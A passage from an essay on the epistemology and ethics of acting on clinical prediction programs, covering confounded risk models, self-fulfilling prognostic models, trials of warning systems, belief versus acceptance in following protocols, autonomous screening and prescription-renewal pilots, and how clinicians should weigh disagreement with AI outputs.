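The asthma case illustrates Durán and Jongsma's thesis that justified belief isn't sufficient for action better than their own sepsis case does. The two groups of physicians in the sepsis case could disagree because they weighed side effects differently, but nobody's values would justify sending the asthma patients home. But a doctor who sent them home would be relying on a second belief, that the risk at home is also 5%, and she has no good grounds for it. The asthma case therefore supports the thesis if the thesis is about beliefs in predictions,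 but if it is about beliefs in what each option would lead to, the case shows only that she lacked a justified belief she needed.

Further testing would not have revealed the problem, because new asthma patients would also have gone to intensive care and about 5% of them would have died. The researchers noticed it because they could read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but decided against using the networks on patients because they might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive care and so looked safe to send home.

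This gives some support to the case for readable models, but readability only helps someone who already suspects what is wrong. Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and found the asthma pattern again. The model also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same explanation for these patterns but said it needed investigation.

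Correcting the model is also hard. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma term or changing it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk. With the invented numbers, deleting the term would put the asthma patients' risk at roughly 10%, still too low. To raise it to 15%, someone would have to know how many asthma patients die at home, and the data can't show that if nearly all of them went to hospital.

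Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the care they will actually get.

### Adding treatment to the model

Giving the program data on which patients had the treatment often doesn't solve the problem, as Van Geloven and colleagues show with a New Zealand model of cardiovascular disease based on more than 400,000 people. For a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes the entry to say that she doesn't take the medication, the risk drops to 8%. She still shouldn't stop taking it, because the likely explanation for the drop is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model left out. Statisticians call such a factor, which affects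 both who gets a treatment and how they fare, a *confounder*.

Leaving out patients who had a different treatment doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used data only from patients who had gone on the machine, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it.

Adding more facts about the patient can make the problem worse. During the pandemic, a model based on more than 17 million British adults associated smoking with a lower risk of dying from covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it probably attributed some of smoking's harm to the disease. The researchers had warned against reading the model causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies because of this association.

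### Predictions that make themselves true

A hospital can't always guard against these problems by checking whether a program stays accurate once doctors start using it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

A hypothetical medical centre gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helped most.

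To use invented numbers, suppose radiotherapy makes no difference to survival among 100 patients with slow-growing tumours but raises it from 20% to 40% among 100 patients with fast-growing ones.

| | Survive, slow-growing | Survive, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before: everyone gets radiotherapy** | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| **After: only slow-growing tumours get it** | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

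The AUC (area under the ROC curve) measures how well the model ranks survivors above patients who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the patients the model expected to do badly now do even worse. Although twenty more people have died, anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The proof covers a simple situation. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, they now treat exactly the patients whose predicted probability is above a cut-off, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors treat the group with the better predicted survival, and treatment doesn't reduce anyone's chance of surviving, the AUC can't fall. But deploying the model is harmful if doctors stop treating a group that benefited from treatment. This is true however accurate the model was before deployment. In simulations, van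 Amsterdam and colleagues found that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 in such harmful cases, without any extreme treatment effects.

A model's AUC can also fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose doctors start prescribing a heart drug, which none of their patients had received before, to those the model predicts are at high risk of a heart attack, and the drug works. Those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls. If the hospital then withdrew the model because its accuracy had declined, it would lose a tool that prevented heart attacks.

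In the radiotherapy example, calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and what happens, gets worse. The model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survive. An earlier paper, *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024), describes a similar lung cancer model as still accurate after doctors start using it, but only its ranking of patients stays accurate.

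Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment hasn't changed or the change makes no difference to the outcome. If the prediction for a group was right before and is still right, the group's outcomes are the same as before. So if the group's treatment changed, the two treatments must lead to the same outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

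"Useless" is too strong, because a model can stay calibrated and still help patients. If the centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from the patients with slow-growing tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have stayed calibrated. Those 100 patients would also have avoided the side effects of a treatment that didn't help them. The theorem shows only that such a model hasn't changed the outcome it predicts.

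Poor calibration after deployment is also hard to interpret. Staff who saw 20% survival where the model predicted 40% might attribute the difference to drift, a change in conditions since the model was built, and retrain the model on recent patients. The new model would correctly predict 20%, which would seem an even stronger reason to withhold radiotherapy.

### Evidence that acting on a program helps

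Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend *cluster randomised trials*, in which researchers randomly choose which groups of clinicians can use a program, then compare patients' outcomes between groups. These trials directly test the program's effect, including the effect of how staff respond to it.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) report a large trial in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025. CONCERN estimates whether an adult hospital patient is getting worse from patterns in nurses' notes, such as how often they check on the patient, and displays a green, yellow or red icon. The researchers randomly assigned 37 hospital units to see the icons and 37 to carry on as usual. They counted 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays with the icons (0.55%) and 265 in 27,869 without them (0.95%). According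 to NEJM Journal Watch, this amounts to one death prevented for every 250 patients.

Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%. This might be how the system saved lives, since staff may have moved patients sooner. But it also makes the number of deaths harder to interpret, because the survival analysis followed patients only until their first bad event. It apparently counted someone who was moved unexpectedly and later died as a transfer rather than a death, which could explain part of the reported fall in deaths. Even so, the trial is much better evidence for acting on the icons than any AUC.

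Better decisions don't guarantee a measurable improvement in patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave 52 of 103 clinicians in Kenya help from a large language model. Experts rated these clinicians' treatment plans as appropriate more often than the other clinicians' plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of the other clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

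Comparisons without randomisation are harder to trust. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* compares patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they didn't. The cardiac arrest rate was 1.06% in the first group and 2.07% in the second. But staff chose which alerts to respond to, and a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond may have ended up in the second group. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a plan for a randomised trial of this kind of program.

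If a new trial is too expensive or would be unethical, an old one may help. *From algorithms to action* suggests looking at the patients in a randomized trial whose assigned treatment happened to match what the program would have recommended. Their average outcome is an estimate of what would happen if doctors always followed the program.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of treatment from ordinary hospital records, but only by making assumptions. For the pneumonia patients, the three main ones would be:

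- *Exchangeability*: among patients with the same recorded facts, those who went home and those who went to hospital didn't differ in any other way that affected survival.
- *Positivity*: some patients of every kind went home and some went to hospital.
- *Consistency*: "hospital" and "home" in the records mean the same care that the doctor is now choosing between.

If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the positivity assumption fails, and no statistical method can recover the 15% from the records alone. Exchangeability is usually the most doubtful assumption, because doctors act on things they never write down. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a review of 79 studies, found that only seven mentioned all three assumptions.

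### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions require only a prediction. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a policymaker considering a rain dance to end a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but the second needs to know only how likely rain is, because umbrellas don't affect the weather and their benefit in the rain is already known.

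The infection alert is mostly an umbrella case. Antibiotics given after the alert can't change whether the baby was infected when the alert sounded, so the 20% doesn't depend on what the doctor does next. She accounts for the benefit and harm of treatment separately from that probability, and can take both from trials of the drugs. This is why the treatment threshold could be worked out without knowing how doctors had treated babies in the past.

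The benefit has to apply to the babies the program finds. If the trials included only babies with obvious symptoms, and the alert also picks up mild infections that would have cleared up by themselves, the average benefit of treatment will be smaller. In the previous calculations, the benefit was 19 times the harm of unnecessary antibiotics. If it were less than four times the harm, the treatment threshold would be above 20%, and the doctor shouldn't treat on the alert alone.

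Durán and Jongsma's sepsis example is closer to the rain dance if the infection hasn't begun. Physicians deciding whether to give preventive antibiotics need to know the baby's risk of infection without the drugs. If doctors in the training data often gave antibiotics early to babies like this one, and the drugs worked, the algorithm will underestimate that risk.

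## Acting on an output without believing it

Suppose the hospital's protocol is to give antibiotics to every baby with an alert. The doctor examines one of these babies, finds him pink and active, and thinks the alert is false, but she orders the antibiotics anyway. Philosophers use the word *acceptance* for taking a claim as a premise in deciding what to do. If a person can accept a claim without believing it, the doctor isn't being inconsistent.

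### Belief and acceptance

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took belief to be a disposition to feel that something is true. Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* quotes a definition of acceptance as "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" something as a premise in some or all contexts.

Beliefs form more or less automatically in response to evidence. If someone offered the doctor £1,000 to believe that the baby is infected, she couldn't do it, although she could easily order the drugs. She might try to acquire the belief indirectly, by avoiding any test result that would count against it, but this is unreliable and a bad way to treat evidence. She can, however, choose to accept that the baby is infected for practical reasons.

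Acceptance can also be confined to one context. A lawyer can accept in court that her client is innocent, and not accept it at brunch with her friends. By contrast, as Soter points out, it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun.

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. In his example, a man planning building work has a range of cost estimates for each part of the job. To be sure that he can afford the work, he takes it for granted that every cost will be at the top of its range. If a friend offered him a bet on the final bill, he would guess a lower figure. Bratman denies that the man is merely supposing or pretending that the costs will be that high, and the man commits real money based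 on that assumption.

Cohen and Bratman differ on whether someone who acts on a belief also accepts it. For Cohen, a person accepts whatever she uses as a premise, whether or not she believes it. Bratman treats beliefs as the default background to decisions, and says a person accepts something only when she adjusts that background. The doctor who thinks the alert is false but acts on it accepts it on both accounts. A colleague who believed the alert and acted on it would accept it only on Cohen's account, which is broader and more convenient for describing pragmatic trust.

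In Bas van Fraassen's sense, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it is right about everything people can observe and commits herself to working with it, but she needn't believe what it implies about things nobody can observe. This kind of acceptance therefore includes a belief, though a weaker one than belief in the theory. Sensible acceptance of a program's output also includes a weaker belief. A doctor who acts on an infection alert about a baby needn't believe that the baby is infected, but she should believe that such alerts are right about as often as the records suggest.

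### Deciding to trust

Soter uses acceptance to explain cases where people seem to have practical reasons to believe something. An athlete might run better if she believed she would beat the odds, and a man might feel he owes it to a friend to believe she is innocent. Neither can simply choose to believe. Soter proposes that they have reason to accept the claim instead.

Bradley (2023), in *Reasons for Belief in Context*, explains such cases without a second attitude. On this view, claims about what people ought to believe are relative to a goal, so the athlete ought to believe that she will win if the goal is winning, but ought not to if the goal is believing what is true. This may well be the right account of the word "ought", but unlike Soter's proposal, it doesn't give the athlete anything to do if she can't believe at will.

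Accepting something that one disbelieves takes work. Soter describes it as noticing where the unwanted belief would affect one's thinking, blocking those effects, and substituting others. Someone who accepts that an unpunctual friend will be on time for lunch arrives a little early, makes no backup plans and tries not to dwell on past lunches. This takes repeated effort, and Soter expects distracted people to slip back into relying on what they believe. A busy doctor who thinks the baby is well could easily forget to check that he gets his second dose. Protocols help because a nurse with a written order will give the dose even if the doctor forgets.

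Richard Holton makes a similar point about trust. In a drama class exercise, people shut their eyes and let themselves fall, and their classmates catch them. They can decide to trust the others without first believing that anyone will catch them. The doctor can decide to go along with the monitor in much the same way, although Holton's kind of trust also includes a readiness to feel betrayed, which would be out of place with a monitor. The person who falls gains some evidence by being caught, and the doctor will gain some if she looks up the blood cultures afterwards.

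### When a policy beats judging each case

The doctor can follow the protocol against her own opinion, but whether she should depends on how reliable her opinions are. Suppose the doctors would withhold antibiotics from 60 of the 200 babies with alerts if the hospital let them. As before, treatment benefits an infected baby by 19 units, and a full course harms an uninfected one by 1. If doctors stop the drugs after a few days when the culture is negative, that harm might be half a unit. The table shows the total gain or loss from letting the doctors decide, compared with treating all 200.

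| Infected babies among the 60 left untreated | If unnecessary treatment means a full course | If it means a few days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +40 | +10.5 |
| 2 | +20 | −9 |
| 3 | 0 | −28.5 |
| 4 | −20 | −48 |

With full courses, the doctors' judgement improves on the protocol only if fewer than 5% of the babies they leave untreated are infected, or fewer than about 2.6% with short courses. These are the treatment thresholds applied to the babies whom doctors think are well. The easier it is to reverse unnecessary treatment, the more reliably doctors must identify well babies to justify departing from the protocol.

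A doctor can't tell how good her judgement is from how sure she feels about one baby, since she might feel equally sure whether one or four of the 60 were infected. To find out, somebody has to count the infected babies. Until then, the case for the protocol is strongest where the doctors' record is unknown and they would be risking the worse error.

The time doctors spend deciding matters too. Suppose two of the 60 are infected, so that with full courses the doctors' judgement gains 20 units. If considering each case delayed treatment for the other 38 infected babies, and each lost a little over half a unit as a result, the gain would disappear.

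Following the protocol is a mistake when the doctor has evidence that the people who wrote it didn't allow for. If she sees that a sensor has slipped, the alert is no evidence about the baby, and the figure of 40 in 200 no longer applies. The best solution is to write the exception into the protocol in terms that anyone can check, such as "unless a sensor has slipped". An exception for any alert the doctor thinks is false would abolish the protocol, because its purpose is to have her act on alerts she doesn't believe.

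A similar policy would be indefensible for the woman with a probable tumour. The operation is irreversible and requires a 95% probability of a tumour, so operating on everyone with a 90% risk would do more harm than good, even if it let surgeons work faster.

Someone who accepts a premise for one decision may also carry it into others. When the doctor starts antibiotics, she can safely proceed as if the baby were infected, because a 20% risk is enough to justify starting them. Suppose she then considers a three-week course, which is justified only if the risk is at least 30%. If she still proceeds as if he were infected, she will order the course even though the risk is too low. She should also not tell the parents that he has an infection. She can safely act on a premise she doesn't believe only when it leads to the same action as the real probability would.

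A doctor who keeps setting her doubts aside may also stop mentioning them, even though they could be the earliest sign that the alert has become less accurate. She can avoid this by following the protocol and writing down that she thought the baby was well. The hospital can then compare her notes with the blood cultures to find out which row of the table applies to it.

### When no clinician forms a belief

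In some systems, no clinician has an opinion about the individual output. The best established of these screen for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first program to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

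The FDA had evidence from a trial of the program on this task. The company tested it on 900 adults with diabetes in primary care clinics and compared its results with those of expert graders. Of the 819 patients with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the program detected 173 of them. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621. It is authorised only for adults not already diagnosed with retinopathy, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. The company has since renamed it LumineticsCore, and the FDA has cleared competing programs, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

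Acting on a positive result requires less trust than acting on a negative one, because a specialist examines everyone the program refers. The 65 false alarms in the trial would have meant an extra appointment for those patients. A patient with a negative result may go a year without another eye examination, and 25 of the 581 negative results in the trial, about 4%, were wrong. Waiting a year is usually tolerable because the disease tends to progress slowly, whether or not anyone believes the result.

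Utah is testing a riskier kind of autonomy, in which a program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and depression. The program checks the patient's identity, reads a photograph of the pill bottle, looks up the latest prescription in a national database, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

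The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, the parties signed it in October 2025. The office and the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension, and stated that this was not an endorsement. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

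The evidence in the company's proposal was weaker than the evidence for the eye program. It came from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that Doctronic's two founders co-wrote. The program's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The figures also measure only agreement with doctors, as with Watson for Oncology.

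Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's suspension. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its members argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, and the American College of Physicians added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The state refused, and officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal.

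That is the main safeguard, and under the agreement it is temporary:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| **Two** | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| **Three** | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases |

In every phase, the program may not handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back. The company reports to the state every month. But the doctor who first prescribed the drug gets no notice of the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the company leaves patients to tell the doctor, although the renewal appears in the database that many record systems use.

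Results from the first five months give some idea of what would happen without advance review. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The program passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

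Out of every 1,000 requests, the program would recommend about 720 renewals, and a physician would query about 65 of them. If it performed equally well in phase three, around 60 of those 65 would go out without any physician seeing them before or after.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives a more flattering agreement rate of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first physician or a second one approved it. But the second physician apparently reviewed only the cases that the first had queried, and some of the renewals that the first approved might also have failed a second review. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information that the program had gathered, so they might well have missed anything important that it failed to ask about. The state has since begun an independent review.

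About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefit, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its page on the pilot's progress. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. Even so, the experiment was growing by October. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had signed on.

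Automatic renewal is easiest to defend for drugs where wrongly renewing or wrongly refusing a prescription does little harm. The original list of 192 drugs includes one such drug, the hay fever tablet loratadine, but it also includes the blood thinner apixaban. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, and one who keeps taking it after his kidneys have got worse may bleed. Both mistakes are hard to reverse, so one policy for the whole list seems hard to justify. The company defends the pilot by pointing out, fairly, that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. In those cases the clinician may not have much of a belief about the patient either.

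If the pilot reaches phase three, most renewals will go ahead without any clinician believing or accepting anything about the particular patient. The officials and managers who decided to let the program's outputs take effect will then be the people who trust it pragmatically. Durán and Jongsma's requirement of a justified belief can still apply to them, but it would require only good grounds for believing that the program makes few enough serious mistakes.

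### Whether credence and preferences are enough

A sceptic could object that acceptance adds nothing here. The doctor who treats a baby with a 20% risk of infection believes that the risk is 20% and that missing an infection is 19 times as bad as treating unnecessarily. These two beliefs explain why she treats him, so she doesn't need the premise that he is infected.

The sceptic can say much the same about the doctor who thinks the alert is false. If 4 in 60 of the babies she feels this way about turn out to be infected, her credence should be nearly 7%, which is above the threshold, whatever her instinct. If she has taken this into account and her credence is still only 2%, she shouldn't treat the baby, unless she cares about what happens when doctors ignore protocols. That concern is then one more preference to include in the calculation.

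The sceptic is right about the 20% case, which makes sense without a theory of acceptance. Fixed policies are harder to explain without one. The hospital may have chosen its protocol by weighing probabilities and harms, but a doctor following it doesn't repeat the calculation. The sceptic will reply that not calculating can itself be the choice with the best expected results. That seems true, and it means that acceptance doesn't separately justify treating the patient. But acceptance still describes what the doctor does once somebody has made that choice.

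Acceptance plays a larger part when attention is limited. If ten things about a baby's care are uncertain, and each could turn out in two ways, there are 1,024 combinations, and no doctor considers them all. Even when she works out whether 20% is above her threshold, she assumes that the wristband is on the right baby and that the vial contains the drug on its label. She isn't certain of either and wouldn't bet her house on them, but she accepts both for the purposes of the calculation. An ideal reasoner could give each a probability and leave nothing out, so the sceptic may be right about ideal reasoners. Anyone else has to decide what to leave out before using credences and preferences to choose an action.

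Teams also need premises that their members don't all believe. Suppose the doctor puts the baby's risk of infection at 20%, the nurse at 10% and the pharmacist at 3%. If each acted on their own figure, the pharmacist would hold back the drug the doctor had ordered. They could discuss the evidence until they agreed, but the baby needs his first dose now, so all three work on the premise that they are treating an infection. The sceptic can accurately describe each of them as believing that the others will follow the protocol and preferring not to get in the way. But each expects the others to work from the shared premise, so the description relies on acceptance rather than replacing it.

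Credence and preferences can therefore explain why having the protocol is reasonable, but they don't describe well how people carry it out. If a new observation lowers the doctor's estimate from 6% to 4%, she will stop the baby's antibiotics if she is acting on her credence, but will continue them until the culture comes back if she has accepted the protocol.

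## Handling a disagreement between clinician and AI

A 75-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath and mild chest pain, and a scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. An AI system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing. But these drugs can cause serious bleeding, and the patient has kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

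Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) invented this case in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*. They stipulate that PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians and has been in routine use for over five years. Real clinical guidelines give no definite answer for clots this small. Pozzi and her co-authors call the situation a disagreement only because the system's output differs from what the clinician would do, and they don't mean that the system has opinions.

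### What the disagreement is about

Dr Parker accepts the diagnosis, so a better scan wouldn't settle her disagreement with PE-TER's recommendation. The disagreement could be about other facts, about how bad the possible outcomes are, or both. Suppose a full dose prevents a serious clot in 3 of every 100 such patients, and causes a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 who have never bled before and 6 of every 100 who have. Someone who thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad should treat only the patients who have never bled. If PE-TER's recommendation depends on the lower bleeding figure, the disagreement is about a fact, and Dr Parker is right because this patient has bled before. But someone who thinks a clot is more than twice as bad as a bleed should treat both groups. If the developers built that view into PE-TER, Dr Parker could accept all its estimates and still reject its recommendation.

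The clinician can work out what the disagreement is about by asking whether she would give the drugs if she accepted the system's risk estimates. If she would, the disagreement is about the facts. If she wouldn't, it is at least partly about what to do. She can't apply this test to a system that displays only a recommendation, which is another reason to prefer one that displays probabilities.

Pozzi and colleagues similarly sort disagreements by whether they concern the evidence, the weight it deserves, or values. PE-TER lacks some of Dr Parker's evidence. She can see that the patient is stable and has heard about their bad experiences with anticoagulants. As for values, both options are cautious, because a full dose guards against a clot and monitoring guards against a bleed.

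Their case is less evenly balanced than they seem to intend. They suppose that PE-TER compared this patient with others who were healthy overall. If it did, it used the wrong reference class for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding, and Dr Parker has a good factual reason to reject the recommendation.

### Replacing one's own reasons

When a clinician and an AI disagree about a purely factual question, the *preemption thesis* implies that the clinician's own view shouldn't count at all if the AI is an authority on that question. According to this thesis, an authority's belief replaces a person's own reasons for belief instead of being added to them. Zagzebski (2014) defends the thesis in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. In her view, people may treat someone as an authority if they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what the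 authority believes than by working it out themselves. Zagzebski is mainly interested in people and religious communities, but she allows that even a GPS system can be an authority, though a weaker kind than a person.

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who applied it to buying and selling shares. Someone who follows a better investor's advice only when it fits her own reasoning will do worse overall than someone who always follows it. In a medical example, a doctor and a program might each judge whether 1,000 scans show a clot.

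| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| **Doctor wrong** | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The doctor and the program disagree on 200 scans, and the program is right on 150 of them. If the doctor always follows the program, she gets 900 scans right. If she sticks to her own view in a random half of the disagreements, she gets about 850 right.

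However, doctors choose when to overrule a program. If the doctor overruled it only for 40 scans where she had noticed something unusual, and was right about 30 of them, she would get 920 right. So the track-record argument works only for someone who can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. A doctor who thinks she can tell should count how often she is right when she overrules the program, because overruling it helps only if she is right more than half the time.

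Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects this way of justifying it. An investor must either sell or not sell, but a believer can also suspend judgement and so avoid the worst outcome, a false belief. Keren therefore thinks that a person who disagrees with an authority should sometimes suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that the authority can also declare the evidence inconclusive, so a person who follows the authority in this too will still have the better record. This reply doesn't work for a program that displays only "clot" or "no clot". Suspending judgement also helps the doctor only temporarily, because she still has to decide whether to treat the patient.

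Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, sees no need for preemption, since a person can give an expert's view much more weight than her own without reducing her own to nothing. Dougherty thinks it makes sense to set one's reasoning aside completely in only two situations. In the first, a person is certain that her reasoning is worthless, which hardly ever happens. In the second, she learns, before starting to think about a question, that the expert is so much better placed that thinking about it would waste her time. This second reason is practical rather than evidential. It applies to a doctor with a long queue of patients who leaves easy scans to a very accurate program, but not to one who has already examined the patient and found something.

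### Lange's alternative

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) argues that preemption is especially risky when the authority is an AI system. Users who know the system's record may assume that it has considered everything they know. The system doesn't hesitate or show its reasoning, so they have few signs of an error. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an opaque verdict no longer understands the diagnosis she is acting on.

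Lange instead proposes a *total evidence* view, on which the output is one reason to be combined with the user's others. The user should withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the area in which the developers validated the system.
- *Reliability undermining*: there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
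- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

This last step makes Lange's view hard to distinguish from preemption. If none of the four conditions holds, the system has probably already considered any reasons the user has, and under the rule she should defer whatever they are, which is also what a defender of preemption would advise. Defenders of preemption can also allow exceptions. Zagzebski, for example, allows that a Catholic may conclude, on reflection, that the Church is no more likely than she is to be right about a particular teaching.

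The remaining difference is mostly in what the user has to do along the way. On Lange's view, the user has to keep thinking about the case to notice whether one of the conditions holds, and if one does, weigh the output against her own reasons. Lange expects this to help experts keep their skills, and sees it as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. But someone who accepts preemption and watches carefully for exceptions would get much the same benefits.

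The default is still sensible, and a total evidence view can explain why. If a program has already weighed a baby's heart rate properly, a doctor who adds the heart rate again is counting it twice. Her own evidence should change her mind only to the extent that the program hasn't used it or has used it badly. When she has nothing to add, following her total evidence therefore amounts to preemption.

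The default will seldom apply. Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close. On the definition Lange uses, an authority must be in a substantially better position than the user. PE-TER performs only about as well as clinicians, so it isn't an authority for Dr Parker, and she also has new evidence. She should weigh its output, but Lange doesn't give her a way to decide how much weight to give it.

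### Combining an examination with the infection alert

For the infection alert, the weight can be calculated. The odds of infection are the probability that a baby is infected divided by the probability that he isn't. When an alert sounds:

Odds after the alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The alert sounds for 80% of infected babies and about 16.8% of uninfected ones, so it multiplies the odds of infection by 0.80 / 0.168, or about 4.75. If the doctor knows nothing else about the baby, the odds rise from 1:19 to 1:4, which means the probability of infection rises from 5% to 20%.

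Now suppose she examines a baby without looking at the monitor, finds him pink and feeding well, and puts his risk of infection at 1%. If the alert then sounds, his odds rise from 1/99 to about 0.048, a probability of about 4.6%, which is just below the 5% treatment threshold. She should now believe he is more than four times as likely to be infected as she had thought, but she should still not give him a full course of antibiotics.

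Any starting estimate above about 1.1% would have put the baby over the threshold, and no doctor can tell a 1% risk from a 1.2% risk by looking at a baby. Little is at stake so close to the threshold, though. Treating this baby would do more harm than good on average, but the net harm would be less than a tenth of the harm of one unnecessary course. For a short course, which the doctor could stop after a negative culture, the threshold is about 2.6%, so the alert would change her action too.

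Other ways of combining the two estimates give different answers:

| Method | Baby's risk | Give a full course? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alert | 1% | No |
| Multiply the odds | 4.6% | No |
| Average the two estimates | 10.5% | Yes |
| Let the alert replace the examination | 20% | Yes |

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* suggests averaging as one plausible way to pool a clinician's probabilities with an algorithm's. Dougherty also recommends averaging, with more weight for whoever has more expertise. A person who is 90% confident should move to about 83% if an expert who deserves twice as much weight is 80% confident.

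Averaging is reasonable when two people have read the same evidence differently. It gives the wrong answer when each has separate evidence, because an average can't exceed the higher of the two estimates. In Dougherty's own example, someone sees grocery bags on the floor and concludes that Jim has been to the market, then rightly becomes more confident when Jill says he has. If both were 80% confident, averaging would leave the first person at 80%.

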